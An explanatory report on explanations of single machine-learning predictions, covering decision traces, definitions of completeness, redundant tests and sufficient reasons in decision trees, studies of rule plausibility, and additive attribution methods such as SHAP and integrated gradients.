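# Complete explanations of single predictions, and whether a full decision trace helps people understand them

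## What a complete explanation of a prediction is

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases. Banks use models to predict who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to predict which patients will get worse. The people affected often want to know why the model gave the output it did. An explanation of a single prediction answers that question for one input.

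For most large models, someone has to use a separate method to construct an explanation after the prediction is made, called a post-hoc explanation. An interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a points formula, reaches its output in a few steps that a person can read, so the steps can serve as the explanation. A decision trace is the full list of steps such a model took from one input to its prediction.

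A decision trace omits nothing the model did, so it seems like the best possible explanation. Experiments can test whether it helps the person reading it, but their results are hard to interpret until we define "complete", because people use the word in several senses.

### A tree that predicts what someone reads

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* has a small example, with the data in its section *Supervised Learning* and the tree in *Basic Models for Supervised Learning*. The data are eighteen observations of one user, who read nine items and skipped nine. The textbook's items are articles on a discussion board, but this report uses emails instead. Each email has four features: its length, whether it starts a new thread or follows up an old one, whether the user knows the author, and where the user reads it. The prediction is the user's action, "reads"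 or "skips".

From these examples a learning algorithm can build the following tree:

- If the email is long, predict "skips".
- If it is short and the thread is new, predict "reads".
- If it is short, a follow-up, and the author is known, predict "reads".
- If it is short, a follow-up, and the author is unknown, predict "skips".

Each line corresponds to a leaf, an end point of the tree, and the conditions on the line are the path to that leaf. The place of reading plays no part. Now take a short follow-up from a known author. Its decision trace is:

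1. Length is short, so continue.
2. Thread is a follow-up, so continue.
3. Author is known, so predict "reads".

Nothing else happened inside the model.

### Five things "complete" can mean

- The explanation shows every step. The email trace does this. It does not show branches that the email never reached, such as the leaf for unknown authors, so it is complete for the prediction and incomplete for the tree.
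- The stated facts are enough to fix the prediction. The trace meets this too. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use this same tree and write the condition as a formula: for every x, if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, then κ(x) = 1. Here the three conditions stand for short, follow-up and known, κ is the function the tree computes, and 1 is "reads". Any email with those three properties gets that prediction, whatever else is true of it. (Enough can be more than enough: a path may contain a redundant test, one that could go while the rest still guaranteed the outcome.)
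- The contributions add up to the output. This makes sense for a formula that awards points and sums them. The tree awards no points, so the requirement does not apply.
- Every input gets an explanation. The share of inputs that get one is the coverage. Three two-valued features make eight kinds of email. Four kinds are long, two are short and new, and the two remaining leaves take one each, so coverage is 100%. Trees do not always manage this. Izza and colleagues have to assume that exactly one path fits each input, and they point to published trees with dead ends, where some inputs fit no path at all.
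- The person has everything they need. Nobody can tell this from the trace alone. The user who wonders why a message sits at the top of the inbox is probably satisfied. A stranger whose follow-ups never get an answer wants to know what to change, and an auditor wants to know where the author rule came from.

### Definitions in the literature

Published definitions divide explanations differently from this list. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) rates them on interpretability and completeness. An interpretable explanation describes a system's internals in a way people can understand, which depends on the reader's knowledge and vocabulary. A complete explanation describes the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations. By that standard the email trace does rather badly. It includes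 every step of one prediction but leaves out most of the model, so a reader can anticipate the outcome for only one of the eight kinds of email, while the four-line tree covers all eight.

A perfectly complete explanation, as Gilpin and colleagues define it, always exists, because one can reveal every operation and parameter. For ResNet, an image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and about 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single picture. A person working through one operation per second would need more than 300 years. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that completeness and interpretability are hard to achieve together, and that researchers should judge an explanation method by how it performs across the whole range of trade-offs between them. They also think it unethical to win trust with a simplified description when users cannot understand its limits.

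*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. Lipton notes two versions of this, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the length of one run through it. A decision tree twenty tests deep can have over a million leaves, but the trace of one prediction is never longer than twenty lines. A person could follow every trace they saw and still not know what the tree does in general. Lipton therefore argues that trees and rule lists are not inherently interpretable, and suggests that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still work around this by limiting depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does to keep its standard decision trees simulatable.

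Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, treat completeness as one of twelve properties on which to evaluate explanations. They summarize completeness as "the whole truth" and a separate property, correctness, as "nothing but the truth". They divide completeness into reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes, and output-completeness, which is how well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs. Models that people can read directly have full reasoning-completeness by definition. A substitute model trained to copy another model's outputs can do well on output-completeness while describing none of the original model's reasoning.

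Output-completeness is easier to measure than reasoning-completeness. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers, lists two checks for it. The preservation check keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation names, to see whether the prediction stays the same, and the deletion check removes those parts, to see whether it changes. Reasoning-completeness is mostly assessed by qualitative comparison. Nauta and colleagues use other properties to cover whether the person has what they need, chiefly "context" (relevance to the user) and "compactness", and they want completeness balanced against the risk of overwhelming people. Of the 312 papers they found that introduced an explanation method, only about one in five tested it with users.

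### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that only interpretable models reliably provide faithful explanations, because their explanation is the computation itself. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Its explanation usually comes from a second model that imitates it. The imitation cannot match the original on every input, because then the original would be unnecessary. The explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for one input in ten. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such explanations or the black box they are meant to explain.

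Suppose the email tree is a black box to an analyst, who fits a simpler rule that the user reads short emails and skips long ones. The rule agrees with the tree on sixteen of the eighteen training examples (89%) and fails on the two short follow-ups from unknown authors. It gives the right prediction for the short follow-up from a known author, and the reason it gives is that the email is short. But that reason is not enough, because the tree predicts "skips" for the same email from an unknown author.

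A stronger argument than the 90% figure is that running both models on an input shows whether their outputs agree, but not whether they agree for the same reason. Rudin illustrates this with an example from criminal justice. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that doesn't, and the linear model could not show whether COMPAS used race. Rudin says COMPAS may well not use race beyond those correlations, but does not claim to know what it computes.

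The claim that "a faithful explanation would equal the model" holds for a substitute for the whole model, but a narrow statement about one prediction can be true without equalling the model. An example is "had this email been long, the prediction would have been 'skips'", which one more run of the hidden tree would confirm. Rudin finds such statements insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that flips the outcome can differ from person to person. That seems right, but a statement can be insufficient for those decisions and still be faithful to the model. Post-hoc explanations can be accurate about some things, but they lack the guarantee that a trace has by construction.

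### What no trace contains

The guarantee covers what the model computed and nothing beyond it.

A trace does not show why the algorithm learned the rule. For the email above, changing the author from "known" to "unknown" flips the prediction. In the textbook's lists of examples, seven of the eighteen emails are long and seven are short and new, which leaves two for each of the other two leaves. The rule behind this prediction therefore rests on two examples, but the trace would look the same if there were two thousand. The trace also doesn't show why the tree tests length first. The algorithm compared the features by log loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the examples. Splitting on length gave 0.417, compared with 0.85 for thread and 1 for author, and the author split was no better than not splitting. *Basic Models for Supervised Learning* also shows a second tree for the same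 data, which stops after the length test and gives every short email a 0.82 probability of "reads". The two trees produce different traces for the same email, and both traces are complete and faithful.

A trace also cannot establish that the input data are true. If someone forged the sender's address, step 3 still reads "author is known". Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, and that they sometimes determine bail decisions. With an error rate of 1% per input, more than half of all COMPAS surveys would contain at least one mistake. For a model with three inputs the figure is about 3%, so small models reduce this problem. Showing the input values in a trace can also help a reader spot an error, but only if the reader knows the right value from another source.

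An explanation can describe a model's rule accurately even when the rule is dangerous to follow. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care urgently would have given them less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. A faithful explanation of such a prediction would still list asthma as a reason for low risk.

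Traces have an advantage in cases like this. When a post-hoc explanation looks absurd, the fault could be in the model or the explanation method, and closer inspection of the explanation won't show which. A faithful trace rules out the explanation method as the cause. Because the trace is complete, a reader can also see what the model ignored. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a transparent model, they could see it. These advantages depend on the reader knowing enough about asthma or crime to notice the problem.

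*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) uses "incompleteness" in another sense, to mean the gap between what people want and the goal they wrote down for the model, and argues that this gap creates the need for explanations. The email tree's goal was to match what the user did. If the user has been meaning to answer more strangers, no trace will show it.

### Simulation, verification and error detection

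Researchers can use different tasks to test whether an explanation helped a person. In simulation, the person gets an input and works out what the model will predict. In verification, the person gets the input, the explanation and a prediction, and checks whether the prediction follows from the other two. In error detection, the person has to notice that a prediction is wrong about the world, even though the model followed its own steps.

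Simulation is close to one common definition of interpretability. *Interpretability*, a chapter of an online book on the subject, gives that definition as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. There is no standard way to test simulation. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and mentions earlier work that measured how far people's estimates were from the true output. Verification takes less work, since a person with the email trace only has to look up three facts.

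Suppose a colleague replies to an old thread with "Thanks, all sorted", and the user, who settled the matter by phone an hour ago, is going to skip it. A reader who is given the tree and the email and asked for the model's prediction sees that the email is short, a follow-up, and from a known author. The reader answers "reads" and passes the simulation test. If the reader is then given the trace and the stated prediction, they confirm each step and pass the verification test. The prediction is still wrong, and neither task gave the reader any reason to suspect it. Having confirmed all three steps, the reader may well feel surer of the answer than before. Someone who overheard the phone call would be best placed to catch the mistake, even without having seen the tree.

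## The decision tree, whose path can be longer than the reason

The decision trace for the short follow-up from a known author has three steps, but the thread test is redundant. A short email from a known author gets "reads" whether or not it starts a new thread. If this one had started a new thread, the tree would have predicted "reads" without testing the author. Since it was a follow-up, the tree also tested the author, whom the user knows, and predicted "reads". For a short follow-up from an unknown author, the length test is redundant, because the tree would also predict "skips" for a long one.

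Izza and colleagues studied how common redundant tests are and how to remove them. They also argue that these tests undermine the belief that decision trees are interpretable.

### The definition of a sufficient reason

The formula that showed the email trace to be enough for its prediction extends to any model κ. Let v be an input whose features have the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and let c be its prediction. A set S of features is sufficient for this prediction if:

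for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then κ(x) = c.

S is a sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, if it meets this condition but would fail it if any one feature were removed. For the short follow-up from a known author, length, thread and author together are sufficient, but they are not a sufficient reason because the thread can be removed. Length and author form a sufficient reason because both are needed. The tree would classify this follow-up as skipped if its author were unknown or if it were long.

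A sufficient reason is smallest only in the sense that no feature can be removed from it. Another reason for the same prediction may have fewer features. For example, the tree skips a long follow-up from an unknown author. Length alone is a sufficient reason, since the tree skips every long email. Thread and author together are another, since the tree skips follow-ups from unknown authors at any length. The trace for this email has a single step, "length is long", so the reason about thread and author uses only features the tree never tested. Izza and colleagues mostly leave such reasons aside and look for ones made of features on the path.

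They also adapt the definition for features with many values, using the range from the path instead of the person's exact value. One of their examples is a published tree for data on repeat offending that tests a person's prior offences, age and juvenile crimes. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the juvenile test is redundant, and the path gives an age range of anything up to 25. An explanation based on being exactly 20 and having exactly two priors would also be correct, but it would not apply to a 21-year-old.

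### A path of five tests with a reason of two

The email tree is tiny, so it might seem that redundant tests come from careless construction. Izza and colleagues' main example is a tree for tic-tac-toe boards, built by a program called OSDT that searches for optimal sparse trees, which are meant to be accurate and small. Each test asks whether player X holds a certain square. The two possible predictions are coded 1 and 0, and the tree has eight leaves:

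- X holds the centre: predict 1.
- Not the centre, but top-left and bottom-left: predict 1.
- Not the centre; top-left; not bottom-left; top-right: predict 1.
- Not the centre; top-left; not bottom-left; not top-right: predict 0.
- Not the centre; not top-left; not bottom-right: predict 0.
- Not the centre; not top-left; bottom-right; bottom-left: predict 1.
- Not the centre; not top-left; bottom-right; not bottom-left; top-right: predict 1.
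- Not the centre; not top-left; bottom-right; not bottom-left; not top-right: predict 0.

Suppose X holds the bottom-right and top-right corners and none of the other three squares. The tree runs all five tests and predicts 1. Now keep those two corners fixed and let the other squares vary. There are eight combinations:

| Centre | Top-left | Bottom-left | Tests the tree runs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
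| no | no | no | 5 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 4 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 4 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

The prediction never changes, so the two corners are sufficient. Removing the X from either corner, while leaving the other squares unchanged, changes the prediction to 0, so the explanation needs both. Three of the five tests on the path (60%) were redundant.

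Writing the tree's rule as a sentence makes the reason easier to see. The tree predicts 1 exactly when X holds the centre, or holds at least one corner on each diagonal. Bottom-right and top-right are on different diagonals, so holding both is enough for a prediction of 1. The tree can't check for "at least one corner on this diagonal" in a single test, so it tests one corner at a time, and the trace includes the tested corners that X doesn't hold.

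### How to find a reason

Izza and colleagues give an algorithm that starts from the path and removes what it can:

1. Fix every feature on the path at its value. Leave all other features free.
2. Pick one fixed feature and free it.
3. Search the tree from the top. At a test on a fixed feature, follow only the branch that matches the path. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch.
4. If the search reaches a leaf with a different prediction, fix the feature again. If it doesn't, leave the feature free.
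5. Do the same for each remaining feature. The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

On the tic-tac-toe path, freeing the centre adds only a leaf that predicts 1, so the centre stays free. Freeing top-left adds a branch that also ends in 1, so top-left stays free too. Freeing bottom-right makes the path "not the centre; not top-left; not bottom-right" reachable. That path predicts 0, so the algorithm fixes bottom-right again. It can then free bottom-left, but it has to keep top-right fixed.

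One pass over the features is enough. Freeing more features can only open more routes through the tree, so if the algorithm could not free a feature earlier, it will not be able to free that feature later.

There is one search per feature on the path, and each search visits a node of the tree at most once. The running time therefore grows at most with the number of features times the size of the tree, so it is polynomial (computer scientists' usual standard for a manageable problem). In practice, for trees from the commercial tool Interpretable AI, removing the redundancy from all the paths of a tree took 0.06 seconds, while training took 70 seconds on average.

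Finding the reason with the fewest features is much harder. For the long follow-up from an unknown author, the algorithm can start with all three features fixed, including the two that the path never tested. If it frees length first, it ends with thread and author, but if it frees thread first, it ends with length alone. The size of the result depends on the order, and with many features there are a great many orders to try.

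To find a smallest sufficient reason, we can list, for every path that ends in a different prediction, the tests on which it disagrees with the path taken. A sufficient reason has to include at least one item from each list, since otherwise an input that matches the reason could still follow that other path. For the tic-tac-toe board there are three paths to 0, and the lists are "bottom-right", "top-right", and "top-left or top-right". The first two lists have one item each, so both corners have to be in the reason, and top-right also covers the third list. When the lists are long and overlap, picking the fewest items that cover them all is a well-known hard problem. Izza and colleagues cite a proof that finding a smallest reason for a decision tree is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that is guaranteed to be fast on large trees, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

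### Why a better tree doesn't solve the problem

Testing the author before the thread in the email tree would only move the redundancy to another email. The trace for a short email from a known author would then have two steps, both needed. But a stranger's short email in a new thread would go through length, author and thread, although length and thread alone guarantee "reads".

A tree can't avoid the extra test, because the two reasons for "reads" overlap. A short new email from a known author fits both "short and new" and "short and known", but a tree sends each email down exactly one path. At least one of the two paths therefore has to include a test that isn't part of its reason.

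Izza and colleagues prove that the number of extra tests can grow without limit. Their proof uses the OR function, which is 1 if any of its m inputs is 1. An example is a fire alarm that should sound if any of its m smoke detectors finds smoke. Suppose a tree computes this correctly for every combination of readings and never repeats a test.

- The tree has to start with some detector. If that one finds smoke, the alarm sounds and the path ends.
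- If it doesn't, the tree has to work out whether any of the other m − 1 detectors has found smoke. That is the same problem with one detector fewer.
- This repeats until one detector is left. The path on which only this last detector finds smoke contains m tests.
- Yet smoke at the last detector is enough to sound the alarm, whatever the others report. The sufficient reason has one feature.

Reordering the tests only changes which detector comes last. With 20 detectors, even the smallest possible tree has a trace that lists 19 clear readings before the one that set off the alarm. When the alarm stays silent, all m readings are needed. Izza and colleagues also prove that, in general, a tree has no redundant tests only if every path is already an irreducible reason, which requires that the reasons for a prediction can be written without overlapping. They think this is very unlikely in practice.

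A learning algorithm can still aim for trees with less redundancy or shorter paths. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) proposes a new criterion for how interpretable a tree is, to use alongside the usual ones, size and depth. The OR proof means that no such criterion can remove redundant tests from every tree.

### How much redundancy real trees have

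Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two tools, Interpretable AI and an older one called ITI. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to a depth of 6, so no path had more than six tests. On average, 32.1% of the paths in these trees contained at least one redundant test, compared with 46.9% for ITI, whose trees were deeper. The preprint gives the same table of detailed results for both tools, even though their averages differ. The depths in the table match the limit set for Interpretable AI, so the figures below are for that tool only.

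| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Paths with a redundant test | Share of possible inputs on those paths | Average share of features on those paths that are redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| mushroom | 20 | 80% | 44% | 24% |
| lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| adult | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| letter | 64 | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| pendigits | 61 | 0% | 0% | none |

The results vary widely between datasets. A test is redundant when the other branch would have led to the same prediction, which is probably rarer when the tree must distinguish ten handwritten digits, as in "pendigits", than when it chooses between two classes. The share of possible inputs gives every combination of feature values equal weight, so it doesn't measure how many real loan applicants would get a trace with a redundant test.

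Paths in trees this shallow have at most six tests, so cutting a quarter of a path removes only one test, or occasionally two. The typical redundant path loses nearly half its features only on data like "car".

Trees that researchers designed to be small and readable did no better. In the published examples from OSDT and a related program, GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of paths had redundant tests. The tic-tac-toe tree had them in six of its eight paths (75%). Izza and colleagues also list 24 trees that textbooks and surveys use as illustrations. Each has at least one path with a redundant test, and the email tree has two such paths out of four.

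The difference in length between path and reason is much larger in deep trees. Without the depth limit, ITI's tree for "adult" is 17 levels deep, and one path of 16 tests has a reason of five features. On a thyroid dataset, a path of 40 tests has a reason of five or six features. Some of the difference is probably due to repetition. ITI's trees often test the same feature several times on one path, for example whether a hormone level is below 10 and then whether it is below 5, and the reason counts that feature once.

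### Are decision trees still interpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that if "interpretable" means having short explanations, people should not call decision trees interpretable. They think trees need explaining like other models, but remain attractive because a program can explain them quickly. They worry that in cases like medical diagnosis, unnecessary items in an explanation might distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

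A follow-up, *No silver bullet* (2023), makes the argument about people more explicit. It calls a model comprehensible if a person can look at it and, without a computer, find a sufficient and irreducible answer to "why this prediction?" The tic-tac-toe tree fails that standard because most people looking at it would supposedly not find the two corners. That may well be right, but the claim isn't based on an experiment with people.

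*No silver bullet* extends the argument to rule lists. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule whose conditions hold makes the prediction. In one of its examples, rule 1 predicts 1 if features 1 and 3 are both on, and rule 2 predicts 0 if features 2, 4 and 6 are all on. For an input with only features 2, 4 and 6 on, rule 2 makes the prediction. Its conditions aren't a sufficient reason for that prediction, because switching on features 1 and 3 would make rule 1 apply first. The reason also has to include that feature 3 is off. Feature 2 then becomes unnecessary, because with it off the rest of the list still predicts 0. A reader can't work this out from rule 2 alone and has to study the rules before and after it.

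For rule lists, computing even one sufficient reason is hard in the worst case, although programs do it quickly on the lists people have tried. *No silver bullet* also proves that even deciding whether some change to the input would alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete, and concludes that expecting people to do it is unrealistic. This seems too strong for interpretable models in general, because hardness results describe what happens as lists grow, and a person can probably handle four short rules.

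There are several other objections to treating the sufficient reason as the real explanation and the trace as a padded version of it.

A trace with a redundant test still leads the reader to the right prediction, but it can mislead them about what mattered. Someone whose trace includes "no juvenile crimes" will naturally assume that this affected the result. The sufficient reason corrects that assumption by leaving the test out. At least for shallow trees, this seems to be a better argument for removing redundant tests than shortening the trace.

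But the sufficient reason omits the order of the tests and some of the tests themselves. Two trees that agree on every input can run quite different tests, and an auditor may care about the difference. If a model must not consult juvenile records, the auditor needs to see whether the tree consulted them, even if they made no difference to the person's prediction.

The reason is also harder to check than the trace. A reader can verify the tic-tac-toe trace by looking up five squares and following the branches. Verifying that two corners are sufficient requires going through the eight combinations in the table, or some equivalent reasoning about the tree. Someone who gets only the short reason is in practice trusting the program that computed it. That program is reliable because it is backed by a proof, but much of the appeal of a decision tree was that the reader did not have to trust a second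 program.

A prediction can also have several sufficient reasons, which raises the question of which to show. Suppose X holds all four corners but not the centre. Any corner from one diagonal together with any corner from the other is a sufficient reason, so there are four. In Izza and colleagues' deeper trees, one path of ten tests had 39 reasons, with about four features each on average. A test that is redundant given one reason can be essential to another, so it isn't quite right to say that the test had no bearing on the prediction. Izza and colleagues suggest that seeing several reasons can help people understand a prediction. That may be true of four reasons, but 39 are much more to read than the ten tests on the path.

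Finally, the definition requires the prediction to hold for every input, including combinations of feature values that never occur. Suppose the user's mail program blocks all follow-ups from strangers. Every short email that can arrive then gets "reads", so length alone would be reason enough. The formal definition still requires the author to be included, to rule out an email that can't exist. One version of Izza and colleagues' method can take into account logical rules that exclude impossible combinations, but somebody has to know what those combinations are and write the rules.

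One can also drop the requirement that a reason hold in every case. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2025) studies probabilistic explanations, in which the stated facts make the prediction very likely but don't guarantee it. In the email tree, three of the four kinds of short email get "reads", so if all four were equally common, "it is short" would be a reason that holds 75% of the time. This reason is shorter, but it is the same rule the analyst guessed when the tree was a black box, and it is wrong for the same emails from strangers.

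### Whether people find shorter rules more convincing

The case against long paths rests on the assumption that people do better with shorter explanations. Izza and colleagues support this by pointing to general limits on human thinking. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) question part of the assumption in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They separate comprehensibility (whether people can apply a rule without mistakes) from plausibility (whether people accept it as an explanation). They agree that a shorter rule takes less effort to read but doubt that it is more convincing.

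Earlier evidence was mixed. In a 1993 study, medical experts reportedly rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short, and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every attribute. In a 2011 study with 100 students, participants found larger models easier to understand when the data was about labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about. They found smaller models easier to understand when the data was about contact lenses, a subject they weren't expected to know.

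One reason a longer rule might convince people is that it gives a fuller picture. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but a description that adds the size, grey skin and tusks sounds more like an elephant. Rules learned from the mushroom data that Fürnkranz and colleagues used can differ in the same way. One classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Another has five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a single ring, and it covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

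The first experiment used 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases. The rules were about mushrooms, traffic accidents by country, quality of life in cities, and film ratings. Crowd workers in the US, the UK and Canada chose which rule in a pair seemed more plausible and said how strongly they preferred it, without knowing how accurate the rules were. The experiment collected 1,002 judgments from 258 participants.

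People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, where the correlation between extra length and preference was 0.37 and 0.20 respectively. For traffic and films, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. People did not favour shorter rules on any of the four datasets.

Part of this preference seems to come from misreading "and". In everyday language "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups put together, but in a rule "and" means that both conditions must hold for the same case. Someone who reads "and" in the everyday way will think each extra condition makes the rule cover more. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this with a new group, who had to pass additional quiz questions in which one of the rules had conditions that could not hold together. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among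 those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. A decision trace also joins conditions with "and", so some readers may misread it in the same way, although Fürnkranz and colleagues suspect that a drawing of the tree would help.

These results don't directly contradict Izza and colleagues. The two rules in a pair were different, often with no conditions in common, so nobody had to choose between a path and the same path without its redundant tests. A rule can also be convincing without being well understood, as the confusion over "and" shows. But the experiment does show that we can't count on people to prefer an explanation because it is shorter.

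Another experiment tested whether people pay attention to how much data a rule rests on. Participants saw the film rules, along with how many films matched each rule and how often the rule was right. In one pair, a rule that matched 995 films was right 52% of the time, and a longer one that matched 55 films was right 53% of the time. Participants tended to prefer rules that were right more often (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no detectable effect. The email trace doesn't show that its last step rests on only two training examples. An obvious remedy is to print that number next to the step, but if people respond as these participants did, many will ignore it.

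## Scoring formulas, whose contributions add up but are misread

A scoring formula uses every feature for each prediction, while a decision tree tests only the features on one path. The formula assigns each feature a number, called its contribution, and adds the contributions to a fixed starting number, called the base. The decision trace is the whole sum, which a reader can check with a calculator.

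Suppose a formula for the email user has a base of −1.0 and these contributions:

- The email is short: +1.2
- The thread is a follow-up: −0.5
- The author is known: +0.8

If an email lacks a property, that property adds nothing to its score. The short follow-up from a known author scores −1.0 + 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.5. The formula turns a score z into a probability with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 gives a probability of about 62%. The prediction is "reads" when the probability is above 50%, which happens when the score is above zero. With these numbers, the formula makes the same prediction as the tree for all eight kinds of email.

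Several common models work this way. A scorecard uses whole-number points, so that people can add them up by hand. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a number learned from data, its coefficient, and passes the sum through the logistic function. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve instead of a single coefficient, so a contribution can rise with age up to 40 and then fall. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, write the general form, for a model without interactions between features, as

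ŷ(x) = σ(β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + β_d f_d(x_d)),

where β₀ is the base and each f is the curve for one feature. In logistic regression each curve is just the feature's value.

### The same contribution can be worth 20 points or 4

Without the known author, the email would have scored −0.3, which is a probability of 43%. The contribution of +0.8 therefore raised the probability by about 20 percentage points and changed the prediction from "skips" to "reads".

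For a second user, who reads very little email, the contributions are the same but the base is −4.0. The same email scores −3.3 without the known author and −2.5 with it. The contribution is still +0.8, but it now raises the probability by only 4 percentage points, from 3.6% to 7.6%. It also can't change the prediction, because even this user's best possible email scores −2.0.

The odds, meaning the probability of "reads" divided by the probability of "skips", change by the same factor for both users. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.8 multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The odds go from 0.74 to 1.65 for the first user and from 0.037 to 0.082 for the second. Few people think in logarithms of odds, and the output they see is a probability. A linear formula for apartment prices avoids this problem because its contributions are already in dollars.

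### Additive completeness

A list of contributions has additive completeness if it adds up exactly to the model's output. For a model F, an input x and a baseline input x′ to compare it with, the contributions a₁ to a_n must satisfy

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n = F(x) − F(x′).

In the email formula, the baseline is a long email in a new thread from an unknown author, which scores −1.0. The contributions add up to 1.5, the difference between −1.0 and 0.5. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that this property is also known as efficiency, and gives a version that compares the prediction with the average prediction over many baselines.

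A scoring formula has this property because adding contributions is how it works. Researchers have also built post-hoc methods that provide it for black-box models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced one called integrated gradients. It starts at the baseline, which for an image might be all black, and moves every feature towards its actual value at the same relative pace. Along the way it measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. A feature's contribution is its total change multiplied by its average sensitivity:

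aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

These contributions add up to the change in the output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice a computer approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are enough.

SHAP, a widely used method by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, is based on the Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing a cost or gain. In its simplest form, SHAP switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each switch. It does this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes. Every order starts at the same baseline output and ends at the same actual output, so the averages also add up to the difference between the two. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of features that, for most models, programs have to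 sample orders or use shortcuts.

Applied to the score of the email formula, both methods return the original contributions of +1.2, −0.5 and +0.8. Applied to its probability, which rises from 26.9% at the baseline to 62.2%, they give different answers:

| Feature | Contribution to the score | Points of probability lost if only this feature returns to the baseline | SHAP, in points | Integrated gradients, in points |
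|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | +1.2 | +29.1 | +27.8 | +28.3 |
| Follow-up | −0.5 | −10.9 | −10.5 | −11.8 |
| Author known | +0.8 | +19.7 | +18.1 | +18.9 |
| Sum | +1.5 | +37.9 | +35.4 | +35.4 |

The most natural way to measure a feature's contribution is to ask how much the probability would fall without it. For this email, those drops add up to 37.9 points, although the total change is only 35.4. SHAP and integrated gradients both give contributions that add up to 35.4, but they divide the total differently, and neither gives the known author 19.7 points, which is how much the probability would fall without that feature.

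### Why a correct sum doesn't show how the model works

The two methods can disagree much more than this. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients raises both numbers together. The first is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. SHAP raises the numbers one at a time and averages over both orders. Raising the first one changes nothing, because the other is still 0, so whichever is raised second gets the credit. Each number is second in one of the two orders, so each gets half. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that choosing between them seems somewhat subjective.

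The contributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the email formula were a short email instead of a long one, length's contribution would be zero, and the sum would still be correct.

Sundararajan and colleagues also deliberately require that two models with the same output for every input get the same contributions, however differently they are built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this as a requirement that contributions ignore every aspect of the model's implementation. This is reasonable for sharing out credit for an output, but it means that the contributions can't describe the model's steps.

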